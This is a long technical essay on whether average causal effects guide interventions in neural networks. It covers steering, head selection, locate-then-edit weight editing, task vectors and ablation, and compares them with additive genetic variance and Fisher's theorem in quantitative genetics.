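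*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found a similar pattern in real models. A probe is a classifier trained to read a feature from activations. The cosine between the probe direction and the difference in means was only 0.25 to 0.46, and steering along the probe direction could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong for the same side effects. Multiplying the cosine by this relative strength gives the probe direction 0.33 to 0.69 of the steering effect of the difference in means.

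This product is a first-order prediction, calculated from the steering effect of one direction, the cosines, and the side effects at each strength. Across 14 directions, it reproduced the shape of the measured curve in all six cases, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, although its values were too low throughout in Gemma. With a limit on side effects, one measured average was therefore enough to predict how other directions would compare.

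A probe's accuracy is a less reliable guide to whether steering will work. In the 35-billion-parameter model, the vector from a probe for risk calibration didn't work, though the probe accounted for 80% of the variance in its target, while the vector from a less accurate probe for deference (74%) did. Joshi and colleagues point out that activations can predict refusal because an earlier layer affects both, in which case changing those activations may not change refusal at all.

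### Choosing heads by their average effects

Most steering acts on the whole residual stream. *Steering at the Source* (2026) suggests that this makes the generated text less coherent because the stream carries so much unrelated information. Steering a few attention heads might preserve coherence better, if researchers knew which ones to choose.

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, choose them by average indirect effect. They start with pairs of prompts such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and collect the model's response to each. Then they run the prose prompt with one head's activation patched in from the verse prompt and calculate

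score = log P(verse response) − log P(prose response)

They average this score over 50 pairs, rank the heads by the result, and steer the top few per cent together. A head's effect is the change in this score from the unpatched run, but that run is the same for every head, so subtracting its score doesn't change the ranking. Because the score covers whole responses, it works for behaviours that can't be identified from a single word.

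They compared five ways of choosing heads on three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. The tasks were inducing refusal, reducing sycophancy and switching to verse. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency:

| How the heads were chosen | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching (a gradient estimate of the same effect) | 0.40 |
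| Probe accuracy | 0.34 |
| At random | 0.27 |
| Zero ablation | 0.26 |

Patching one head at a time ignores interactions between heads, even though steering then changes many heads at once. Patching still chose better heads than the probes did, and a linear approximation of it did equally well. Ranking heads is the least demanding use of an average effect, but some average effects are inadequate even for that. Ranking by the average effect of zero ablation was no better than chance, probably because zero ablation measures what the model loses without a head instead of what happens when the head carries the new behaviour.

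The advantage also depended on the steering method. With difference-in-means steering, at least one causal ranking (from patching or ablation) significantly beat the probe or random baseline in 94% of comparisons. With a learned intervention, this fell to 44%.

Each success rate in the table averages over 120 combinations of strength and number of heads, so the table doesn't compare the methods at their best. For refusal in Qwen, steering 5% of the heads succeeded up to 90% of the time when the heads were chosen by patching, and up to 68% when they were chosen at random. Steering a random 10% of the heads succeeded up to 94% of the time. Steering every head also succeeded 94% of the time at strength 1, but only 6% at strength 2. Choosing heads by patching made it possible to steer fewer of them, but didn't raise the best success rate.

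The researchers measured all these rates on the same prompts they used to build the vectors. On new datasets, the best settings succeeded on 40–80% of prompts for refusal, 20–80% for verse and 10–30% for sycophancy. In Qwen, steering a random 3% of heads against sycophancy had succeeded on every original prompt.

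## Do edits to a network's weights keep their effect when other things change?

Unlike a steering vector, a weight edit stays in the network and acts on every later input, including inputs unrelated to the fact or behaviour the researcher wanted to change. Any further edit starts from the edited network.

A layer that only multiplies its input k by a matrix W shows what follows from this. After an edit Δ, its output is Wk + Δk. The change in the weights is the same for every input, but the change in the output, Δk, can be large for one input and zero for another. Two edits to the same matrix add exactly, because together they change the output by Δ₁k + Δ₂k. Edits to two consecutive matrices don't:

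(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁)k = W₂W₁k + W₂Δ₁k + Δ₂W₁k + Δ₂Δ₁k

The last term is an interaction, and it appears even though nothing here is nonlinear.

### Choosing a layer by its average effect

ROME and MEMIT, two methods from 2022, established the approach called locate-then-edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes how they work. The locating step is a form of denoising called causal tracing. Researchers run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and add random noise to the subject, which in this example cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the clean activations in a few adjacent layers and measure how much of the probability returns. Averaged over many facts, the effect of restoring MLPs is largest in the early layers, so ROME edits one MLP there (layer 6 of 28 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model)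 and MEMIT spreads its edit over several.

The editing step treats an MLP's second weight matrix as a memory that turns a key k into a value v. The key is the MLP's internal activation at the last token of the subject. Gradient descent finds a new value v* that makes the model give the new answer, and the method then changes W so that k produces v* while other keys produce roughly what they did before. If r is the required change, v* − Wk, the simplest edit is

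Δ = r kᵀ / (kᵀk)

An input with another key k′ then receives r multiplied by kᵀk′ / (kᵀk), so the edit affects other facts to the extent that their keys overlap with k. ROME and MEMIT reduce this spillover by accounting for which keys are common in ordinary text.

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing identifies good layers to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly, edited each one at several layers, and compared the edit's success with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

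These percentages partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the failure at that layer probably accounts for most of the variance and leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. Layer choice then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

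Tracing did best when Hase and colleagues edited under the conditions of the tracing experiment, with noise on the subject and the correct answer as the target. This makes sense because a tracing effect describes a layer while the rest of the network is processing a corrupted prompt, and an ordinary edit has to work on a clean one. Even under matched conditions, tracing added only about 3 points. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute to the residual stream.

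### What became of the located layer

The layer that tracing finds can also vary with the wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing three different sentences about the Eiffel Tower being in Paris led to layers 16, 12 and 20. *Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to choose layers, but reports that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after developers trained the model to follow instructions.

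A fixed layer can work well if researchers choose it by the right average. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts at every layer and compared the best single layer for a whole dataset with the best layer for each fact. Usually the difference was tiny. It was largest on a dataset called WikiBio:

| Success of edits on WikiBio | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
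|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Best fixed layer | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Layer chosen by tracing | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Datta and colleagues chose the fixed layer in the table using the test facts, which gives it an advantage, but layers chosen on other datasets also did well. So the average effect of editing a layer is a good guide to the next edit there. The average effect of restoring the layer's activations is a worse guide because it measures a different intervention.

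Tracing is useful in some cases. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), layers chosen by tracing beat the last three layers on most measures, though by less than half a point on several. The last layers are also a weak baseline, given how badly the last layer did in GPT-J.

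A successful edit doesn't show where a network stores something. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a standard steering method, heads chosen by probes worked far better than random ones. They then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. The random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training that wasn't restricted to particular heads, so the chosen heads' original advantage had come largely from the steering method. When they tested 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own, though none of the five had stood out in the probes.

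### Thousands of edits

An invented example shows how one edit can spoil another. A single layer outputs 0 for two facts, whose keys have length 1 and a dot product of 0.5. We want to edit the layer to output 1 for fact A and −1 for fact B.

| How we calculate the edits | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|
| Each from the original weights, then added | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A first, then B from the edited weights | 0.25 | −1 |
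| Both together | 1 | −1 |

Editing fact B after fact A removes three-quarters of the first edit's effect. This happens because each edit also shifts the layer's output for the other fact, like two overlapping steering vectors. The edits don't interact, since the layer is linear and the weight changes add exactly. Calculating the two edits together accounts for these shifts.

The same difference appears in real models. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried making 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they made the edits one at a time, MEMIT and a newer method, AlphaEdit, both failed after about 2,000, and the model's general language ability collapsed too. All 10,000 edits still worked if they were calculated together, so the model had room for the new facts and the failure came from calculating the edits one at a time.

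Liu and colleagues then derived a way to make edits one at a time and still arrive at the joint solution after each step. It keeps a running matrix that summarises all the earlier keys. These are their results for Qwen3-8B on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts for testing edits:

| | 1,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer to the original prompt | 98.8% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
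| New answer to a paraphrase | 54.4% | 51.6% | 49.0% |
| Unchanged answer to other prompts (locality) | 11.3% | 9.9% | 8.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.5% | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| Size of the weights in layer 4 | 170 | 193 | 212 |

They attribute the collapse of the older methods to drift in the weights. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the size of the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits, t. If each edit protects the earlier keys, the growth is at most proportional to log t, and under the joint solution the size stays below a fixed limit. These are worst-case bounds that assume the keys and the required changes stay bounded. This assumption fails near a collapse, because both can grow with the weights. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) adds that repeated edits distort the directions in which the original matrices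 act most strongly, and that general abilities depend on these directions.

Older edits tend to lose more of their effect, as A did in the example. *HiEdit* (2026) shows cases from runs of up to 20,000 edits in which several standard methods lose the early facts in particular. But earlier edits can also make later ones more successful. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in *More Edits, More Stable* for methods that rescale each edit using running statistics from the previous ones. Without the rescaling, performance collapsed immediately.

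Editing several facts about one subject is hard because their keys overlap almost completely. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activation at the end of "Eiffel Tower" can't depend on whether the words that follow are about its city or its architect. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes a method for this case. The method's overall score in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.3% after 20 successive edits to 59.2% after 40.

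Liu and colleagues' guarantee holds for edits to one layer, or to several layers whose targets don't depend on each other. If an edit to an early layer changes the keys that reach a later one, editing step by step may give a different result from editing jointly. This kind of dependence produces the Δ₂Δ₁k term. Liu and colleagues report that their method still performs well in such cases, sometimes better than joint editing.

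### Paraphrases and neighbouring facts

The table also shows that an edit's effect depends on the prompt. After 1,000 edits, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer to 98.8% of the original prompts but only 54.4% of the paraphrases. Hase and colleagues mention that CounterFact's paraphrases put unrelated text before the question. That text can change the subject's activation, and therefore the key, without changing the fact. On ZsRE, another standard dataset, the figure for paraphrases was 89.1%.

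The low locality score of 11.3% is hard to interpret. Park and Jo (2026) point out in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* that a score based on whether a model generates the right answer about a neighbouring subject also depends on whether it knew that answer before the edit. The fall from 11.3% after 1,000 edits to 8.8% after 10,000 is easier to read as damage from the last 9,000, though it leaves out any damage from the first 1,000. On ZsRE, locality fell only from 38.2% to 37.2%.

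Locality scores also depend on which other prompts are tested. In the multimodal study, all three ways of choosing layers scored 96–97 on the ordinary locality test but 17–20 on a finer-grained one. An average over prompts unlike the edited fact is weak evidence of how the edit affects the facts closest to it.

Park and Jo also found a case where the model lost the edited fact itself as its state changed. They studied models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. The standard method fits the edit to the state in which the whole answer is blank. This worked for one-token answers, but success fell sharply as answers got longer, because the model then had to pass through states in which some tokens were already filled in. Including such states in the fitting recovered much of the lost performance.

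### Adding and subtracting task vectors

Weight changes from fine-tuning on whole tasks often keep their effects when added together. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2022) introduced task vectors, which are the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights. Adding several task vectors to one model produced a model that could do all the tasks, often nearly as well as the separately fine-tuned ones. Subtracting a vector learned from toxic text made a language model's output less toxic.

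The expansion used for steering vectors shows when this should work. If θ is the original weights and τ and σ are two task vectors, then on a given input

f(θ + τ + σ) ≈ f(θ) + effect of τ alone + effect of σ alone + τᵀHσ

where H is now the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. For the effects to add, the last term has to be small. For the combined model to do both tasks well, σ also has to have little effect on the inputs of τ's task, and τ on the inputs of σ's. Additivity isn't enough for this, as the two-fact example showed. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues called the stronger property weight disentanglement in 2023.

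Both vectors must also come from the same original model. In networks trained separately, neurons with the same function can be in different positions, so adding the weights entry by entry combines the weights of unrelated neurons. As researchers add more vectors, the model moves further from θ and the expansion becomes less reliable. Entries with opposite signs also cancel. Researchers therefore usually scale the vectors down and choose the scale by testing.

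Subtracting a vector τ from the weights reverses the first-order effect of adding it but not the second-order term ½τᵀHτ, so adding and subtracting τ don't generally have equal and opposite effects. A model that gets worse at a task after subtraction may have lost the skill, or may just have moved to weights that work badly for that task.

### Ablating a circuit in a 1.5-billion-parameter model

Weight edits can also remove components. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, compared patching and ablation on the IOI task in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The study used five pairs of names, each giving two prompts with opposite answers. For each pair, Khemais searched 364 heads and MLPs for up to six that would carry the answer from one prompt to the other when patched, then ablated that same set on each prompt.

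| Names | Gap between patching and ablation | Difference restored by patching | Difference left after ablation | Interaction between two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Mike | 0.852 | 1.000 | 0.761 | – |
| Mary and John | 0.678 | 1.000 | 0.245 | 0.124 |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.546 | 0.999 | 0.168 | 0.066 |
| Alice and Bob | 0.489 | 0.963 | 0.224 | 0.327 |
| Lucy and Sam | 0.224 | 0.673 | 0.396 | – |

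For Anna and Mike, patching six heads fully restored the difference between the two prompts, but ablating the same heads left 76% of it in place. The heads patching found were sufficient to produce the answer, but largely unnecessary. The smallest gap, 0.224, was for the one circuit that the search never completed. Among the circuits that patching recovered well, the gap was at least 0.489.

Patching and ablation measure different things, so some gap between their results is expected. Ablating components together is a more specific test of interaction. In each of the three circuits that contained an MLP, Khemais ablated one head and one MLP from different layers, both separately and together. The joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 7–33% of their combined size. Because only one pair was tested in each circuit, this shows that such interactions exist in a pretrained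 model but not how large they usually are.

Khemais did these ablations by setting activations to zero rather than by changing weights. He proves elsewhere that the two methods are equivalent for one component and argues, without checking, that they are also equivalent for several. The argument seems sound, since a component whose output is always zero adds nothing to the residual stream, whatever the other components do.

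Khemais edited the weights of five small transformers trained for the purpose and compared the joint effect of the edits with a prediction that holds every other component's output fixed. The prediction's error has two parts: the effect of each layer's edit on later computation by itself, and the interaction between layers. Over 1,440 measurements, the median error was 0.30 logits, smaller than the median interaction of 0.59, because the two parts often partly cancelled. A joint prediction can therefore look accurate even when the interactions between layers are large.

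### One weight on many tokens

If weights were easy to interpret one at a time, they would give a description of the network that doesn't depend on the prompt. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson tested this idea on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model in terms of virtual weights, which are the direct connections between units such as an input token and an output token. Each virtual weight is a product of the real weight matrices along one path.

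Training can't set these connections independently. The model has 4,096 tokens, so about 16.8 million virtual weights connect an input token directly to an output token. But these weights are all determined by about 2.1 million numbers, 256 for each token as an input and 256 for each token as an output. Some connections are therefore by-products of others. For example, the model's largest direct weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues call useless or harmful weights like this one interference weights.

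They score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the output probabilities. For a weight w from a source with activation s to an output token j with probability p, it is

½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

The weight w is constant, but its effect depends on whether the source is active and whether token j is a plausible continuation. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because contributions from other paths nearly always outweigh it.

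Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they ablate the weight. On a single token, the loss changes by

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if j is the right answer

and by the logarithm alone if it isn't. Take s = 1, w = 2 and p = 0.1. Ablating the weight raises the loss by 1.91 when j is right and lowers it by 0.09 when j is wrong. If p stays at 0.1, the weight is helpful on average only if j is right more than about 4.5% of the time. A change in the mixture of text could reverse the sign without any change in the weight.

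Individual weights in the trained model typically help on some tokens and hurt on others, even when their average effect is clearly positive. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a billion tokens to estimate the averages for a sample of weights. They counted a weight as helpful or harmful only if the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but at moderate effectiveness helpful and harmful ones were mixed. Effectiveness takes much less compute to calculate than these averages. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.4, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

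Even an effective filter leaves a network that is hard to read. Of 7,765 sampled weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, which would mean well over 100 million of the full 331 million. Reading weights separately can also be misleading. For one feature that responds to new lines, the largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant sum.

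These ablations also don't correspond to any edit of the real parameters. The 256 numbers that represent "IN" on the input side help determine its connections to all 4,096 output tokens, so an edit that weakens its connection to "utions" will generally also change the scores of tokens that do follow "IN".

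## Why do average effects work well in genetics, and do the reasons hold for networks?

Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, reviewed estimates from humans, livestock and laboratory animals. They found that additive variance, the part explained by summing the average effects of variants, typically makes up over half of a trait's genetic variance, and often nearly all of it. Additive variance is this large even though genes interact physically all the time. Their products switch other genes on and off, combine into complexes and pass signals along shared pathways.

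Some of the evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share all their genetic variants, so they also share every combination of them. Fraternal twins share on average half of the additive effects but only a quarter of the pairwise interactions, because sharing an interaction requires sharing both variants. If genetic variation were purely additive and a shared upbringing had no effect, the correlation between identical twins would be exactly twice that between fraternal twins. Interactions would make the ratio larger. Across 86 traits from Australian twin studies, the average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins.

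A shared upbringing lowers the ratio, so it could cancel out the effect of interactions and hide them. Hill and colleagues thought exact cancellation across so many traits was unlikely, but twin correlations can't show whether it happens for a single trait. *Beneath the surface of the sum*, an essay by the geneticist Gusev, gives the example of school performance, with correlations of 0.86 for identical twins and 0.49 for fraternal twins. These correlations fit a trait with 74% additive variance and 12% from shared upbringing, but they also fit one with 20% additive variance, 35% from interactions and 30% from shared upbringing.

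Gusev separates two meanings of epistasis that people often confuse. Biological epistasis is interaction among the causes of a trait. Statistical epistasis is the variance left over after the best additive fit. Bristle number in fruit flies has a lot of biological epistasis but little statistical epistasis. Hill and colleagues report that molecular studies found substantial interactions between the genes involved, yet about 80% of the genetic variance is additive.

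### Rare variants and straight lines

Hill and colleagues explain this gap by the frequencies of variants in populations. Their argument is easiest to follow for a single gene with two copies, where one working copy is enough to produce the trait. This is complete dominance, and it is also an OR gate, since either copy can do the job alone. Score the trait 1 if present and 0 if absent, and suppose that mating is random:

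| Frequency of the working variant | Organisms with the trait | Genetic variance | Additive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 0.154 | 95% |
| 50% | 75% | 0.188 | 67% |
| 90% | 99% | 0.010 | 18% |

When the working variant is rare, hardly any organism has two copies, so the additive model only has to fit the difference between zero copies and one. A straight line can always fit two points. When the working variant is common, the trait varies only because a few organisms have no working copy, and a straight line fits badly. But genes like this also contribute very little variance. If a trait depended on equal numbers of genes with the working variant at 10% frequency and at 90%, the additive share would be 90% overall, much closer to the first line of the table than to the last.

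Variants in real populations tend to be either rare or very common. A new mutation starts as a single copy and usually disappears by chance before it can spread, so most places where the genome varies have one common variant and one rare one. The variant that raises the trait may be either one, so its frequency tends to be near 0 or near 1, about equally often.

The same argument applies to interactions between genes. In one of Hill and colleagues' models, a trait is highest when two genes match and lowest when they don't. If the variants of both genes have a frequency of 50%, every average effect and the additive share are zero. The share is 43% at a frequency of 30%, and 88% at 10%. It is 92% when averaged over the frequencies expected in a population of 1,000 without selection. The shares were 78%, 85% and 42% in three published cases that Hill and colleagues had chosen as examples of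 extreme interaction.

Gusev's simulations seem to contradict this, because they show additive models doing worst when variants are rare. In his model, the trait is the number of copies of a variant at one gene multiplied by the number at another. An additive model captures 17% of the resulting variance when both variants have a frequency of 5%, and 80% when both are at 50%. For independent genes, the share in this model is

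4p / (1 + 3p)

which gives both figures. The model is like an AND gate. Each variant does nothing unless the organism also has the other one, and when both are rare it usually doesn't.

But if the same two variants had frequencies of 95%, the additive share would be 99%. With the strength of the interaction unchanged, the total variance would be about 64 times as large as at 5%. Gusev instead held the interaction variance fixed at every frequency, so the cases that the additive model fits badly didn't become less important. When he drew variants from the whole range of frequencies, the additive model captured over 80% of the variance, even though he built the traits entirely from pairwise interactions. When all the interacting variants had frequencies below 20%, it captured less than half.

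So the argument requires a rough balance between the two ends of the frequency range, not just rarity. Hill and colleagues say that it assumes no link between a variant's frequency and how it interacts. Selection can create such a link by keeping harmful recessive variants rare and the working variant common, as in the last line of the table. When Hill and colleagues simulated these variants, the additive share was only 44%.

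The argument fails when many genes are redundant. In a model with 100 genes, where any one gene is enough to produce the trait, the additive share is zero to two decimal places at every frequency they tried. They reject this model for real traits because it can't explain why siblings resemble each other.

### What a large additive share leaves open

An additive share of 90% doesn't mean that 90% of the biology is additive. The geneticists Huang and Mackay made this objection in 2016, and Gusev quotes their conclusion that very restrictive conditions must hold for the division of variance to correspond to how genes act. In the table, for example, the same OR gate has an additive share of 95% or 18%, depending on how common the working variant is.

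Interactions can also determine the size of the additive variance. In *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, Monnahan and Kelly (2015) bred yellow monkeyflowers (*Mimulus guttatus*) that were nearly identical except at two regions of the genome. They measured all nine combinations of variants for each of 11 pairs of regions, and the interactions were typically about as large as the separate effects. They then calculated the variance in hypothetical populations with various frequencies of these variants. In most cases, 60–80% of it was additive.

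They repeated the calculation using only the effects measured one region at a time. For the number of days until flowering, this reduced the average additive variance from 0.62 to 0.11. For flower width it had the opposite effect, raising the additive variance from 0.23 to 0.29. Some regions' average effects even changed sign with the genetic background. (Monnahan and Kelly treated the pairs they hadn't measured as additive, so they may have missed some interactions.)

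Over time, selection could reduce the share of variance that the additive model explains. Hemani, Knott and Haley (2013), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Epistasis and the Missing Heritability*, simulated 56 ways in which two genes could determine a trait that directly affects survival or reproduction, 51 of them with interactions. Selection moved the variants towards frequencies at which neither gene had much effect on average. This removed almost all the additive variance, but many interacting variants persisted because their good and bad effects balanced. On this view, the frequencies that make Hill and colleagues' additive shares high don't last under selection.

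Hemani and colleagues also suggest why researchers might miss interactions. Studies often measure a marker near the causal variant instead of the variant itself. If the two are imperfectly correlated, the signal of an interaction fades faster than an additive signal does, so a pair of interacting genes can look additive. However, their simulations apply to traits under direct selection, and Hill and colleagues had already found evidence of substantial additive variance in traits closely tied to fitness.

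Even a good additive model of a population may not predict how removing a variant affects an individual. Gusev simulated lowering a trait such as cholesterol by repeatedly removing the variant with the largest positive average effect from each person. When the interactions involved mostly rare variants, these removals often raised the trait instead. A few people ran out of variants to remove while still above the target level. When the interacting variants covered the full range of frequencies, the trait generally fell as intended.

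Distinct mechanisms can also mask one another in an average, though people disagree about how much this matters. Suppose a trait has two possible causes and a variant affects only the second. The variant has an effect of 1 in the 10% of people in whom the first cause is weak and no effect in anyone else, so its average effect is 0.1. Some argue that this average hides the second cause. Others argue that if the second cause produces any variation in the trait, a large enough study will find it.

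The numbers partly support both views. A large study would detect the variant's average effect of 0.1, but it would greatly understate the variant's importance for the people it affects. If half of people carry the variant, independently of the first cause, the variant produces a variance of 0.025 in the trait, but its average effect accounts for only 0.0025. If the variant worked in everyone, both numbers would be 0.25. So when it works in only a tenth of people, the variance it produces falls to a tenth, but the part explained by its average effect falls to a hundredth.

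### Signs that backgrounds matter little

The arguments so far show that additive variance is compatible with strong interactions, but they don't show that strong interactions are common. Several findings suggest that most common variants in humans have about the same effect in different backgrounds.

Lee and colleagues point out that effects estimated in East Asians correlate strongly with those estimated in Europeans. The two populations differ in how common each variant is and in which variants occur together, so their average effects are taken over different mixes of genetic backgrounds. The simplest explanation for the agreement is that the effects don't depend much on the background. Brandes, Weissbrod and Linial (2022), in *Open problems in human trait genetics*, add that finding the same association in several ancestries is strong evidence that it is causal, because the same confounding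 is unlikely to occur in all of them.

Brandes and colleagues also list non-additive effects among 16 unsolved problems. They report that polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many variants, generally transfer poorly between ancestries. Poor transfer doesn't prove that the effects depend on genetic background, because the scores may rely on markers whose correlation with the causal variants differs between populations.

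Direct searches for interactions have mostly failed. Gusev cites a search in about 3.6 million people that found no evidence of interaction among roughly 1,000 common variants associated with height. An earlier report of many interactions affecting gene expression was retracted. Even variants with large effects seem to combine additively with common ones. For example, a harmful variant in one of the BRCA genes greatly raises the risk of breast cancer. A rise of one standard deviation in the polygenic score multiplies the odds of the disease by 1.44 for women with such a variant and by 1.57 for other women, a difference well within the margin of error.

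Lee and colleagues suggest that interactions are weak because most variants have tiny effects. Thousands of sites influence a typical human trait, and a common variant at one site often explains less than 1% of the variation. If each variant disturbs the body only slightly, departures from additivity should be smaller still. I find this the most convincing explanation for common variants. For rare variants, researchers can test whether a polygenic score interacts with a single harmful variant, but they don't yet have enough data to test for interactions between individual rare variants.

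### Fisher's theorem and gradient descent

Fisher also had a theoretical use for average effects, which doesn't require interactions to be weak. He wanted to isolate the part of evolutionary change that natural selection causes directly. In *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank writes the change in a population's mean as

Δz̄ = b · Δp + p′ · Δb

where b contains the average effects (and the constant) from the regression, p contains the gene frequencies, and p′ contains the frequencies after the change. The first term is the change in frequencies with the average effects held fixed. The second is the change in the average effects. The equation is exact, because it is just the rule for the change in a product.

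Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection covers the case where the trait is fitness, or relative success in reproduction. If fitness is scaled to have a mean of 1, the partial change given by the first term equals the additive variance in fitness.

The pair of genes that need each other can illustrate this. Let an organism's fitness be 0.75, plus 1 if it has both variant A and variant B. If the two variants are independent and each has a frequency of 0.5, mean fitness is 1 and each average effect is 0.5. Selection raises both frequencies to 0.625, so the first term is

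0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.125

which is the additive variance we calculated for this pair earlier. The total change is larger. Once recombination has shuffled the variants into independent combinations again, mean fitness is about 1.141. The other 0.016 of the increase comes from the second term, since each variant has become more useful as its partner has become more common.

Before that shuffling, mean fitness would be 1.1875, because organisms with both variants leave the most offspring. But parents pass on genes, and recombination breaks up many of the combinations. According to Frank, this is the logic behind Fisher's choice to attribute only the changes in gene frequencies to selection and treat everything else as context.

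Frank argues that machine learning assigns credit in a similar way. During training, backpropagation uses the chain rule to calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight if the other weights stayed the same. Gradient descent then adjusts every weight according to its own derivative. Natural selection and gradient descent both act on partial effects, even though many parts change at once, and both produce working designs.

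Frank concedes that Fisher's theorem leaves out the second term, so it doesn't give the total change in fitness, and that nonlinear interactions make it harder to assign credit in both cases. He also concedes that the equation is purely descriptive and supports a causal claim only once someone has decided what to hold fixed. Several biologists reject Fisher's decision. Frank thinks the partial and total accounts are both worth understanding.

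The parallel between gradient descent and natural selection supports a narrower use of average effects than the one in ablation studies. Gradient descent measures all the derivatives again after each small step, and natural selection works on new average effects in each generation, so neither process relies on an old average for long. Zeroing an attention head is one large step, and the success of training is little evidence that the average predicts the result.

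### A network that meets the conditions

*A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025) shows how much an average can recover under favourable conditions. Arcadia Science, a biology research company, trained a small network to predict five traits from 10,000 simulated genomes. Each genome had 64 genes, with variants coded as −1 and 1. Each gene had its own effect and interacted with at most one other gene. The additive share ranged from 100% for the first trait to 12% for the last, and the network predicted all five almost perfectly on new genomes.

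The analysis takes the network's derivative with respect to each gene, separately for each genome. If gene i has its own effect βᵢ and an interaction βᵢⱼ with gene j, this sensitivity should be

βᵢ + βᵢⱼxⱼ

where xⱼ is the variant at gene j. Both variants of every gene were equally common, so xⱼ averages 0 and has a variance of 1. The mean sensitivity should therefore equal βᵢ, and the variance of the sensitivity should equal βᵢⱼ². The means matched the true effects closely for every trait. The variances also followed the true interactions closely but were only about 0.8 times as large as they should have been.

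The mean recovers a gene's own effect here because each gene's two variants are equally common. If gene j had variant 1 in 90% of genomes, the mean would be βᵢ + 0.8βᵢⱼ. Researchers can use the variance to find which genes interact with others without testing any pairs, though finding the partner takes a further step. The same idea could help them decide which components of a language model to test together, but this experiment analysed the effects of a network's inputs, not of its internal parts. The main analysis also used noise-free data with uncorrelated genes.

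### Genomes and language models compared

Frank compares selection with training, but none of the geneticists discussed here compares genes with ablated components. The comparisons below go beyond their work, and nobody has tested them as a group.

Every component of a network is normally on, so an ablation study works at one end of the frequency range. An additive model fits badly at that end if two components can replace each other. The two interacting rows of DNABERT-2 behave almost exactly like the two copies of a dominant gene, with an additive share of only 20% near this end and 95% near the other. Geneticists can accept the poor fit because genes at the other end supply most of the variance, but it is a problem for a researcher who plans to remove both rows.

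Redundancy is also easier to rule out in genomes. Hill and colleagues could dismiss their model with 100 interchangeable genes because siblings resemble each other. We have no such general evidence against redundancy in networks, and the backups in the IOI circuit are direct evidence of some. These backups are also an extreme case of masking. In the example of the trait with two causes, the first cause was weak in 10% of people, but the name movers are never missing in an intact GPT-2, so no number of ordinary prompts will show what the backups do without them.

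The size of the intervention matters too. Most common genetic variants change a trait slightly, while ablation removes a component completely, which makes it more like a knockout experiment, in which biologists disable a gene. Hemani and colleagues note that knockouts routinely reveal interactions. A second knockout sometimes masks the effect of the first, as with the two rows of SmolLM2 that do little harm when removed together. In other cases, the trait changes only when both genes are disabled, as with the rows of DNABERT-2. So the genetic evidence that best matches ablation doesn't support additivity.

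Smaller interventions should usually help, because halving two changes cuts their interaction to about a quarter but their separate effects only to about half. This doesn't work for changes to the weights if the outcome is the training loss, because near a minimum of the loss the separate effects also fall to about a quarter, and the interaction stays just as large relative to them. Similarly, selection in Hemani and colleagues' simulations removed the additive variance and left the rest.

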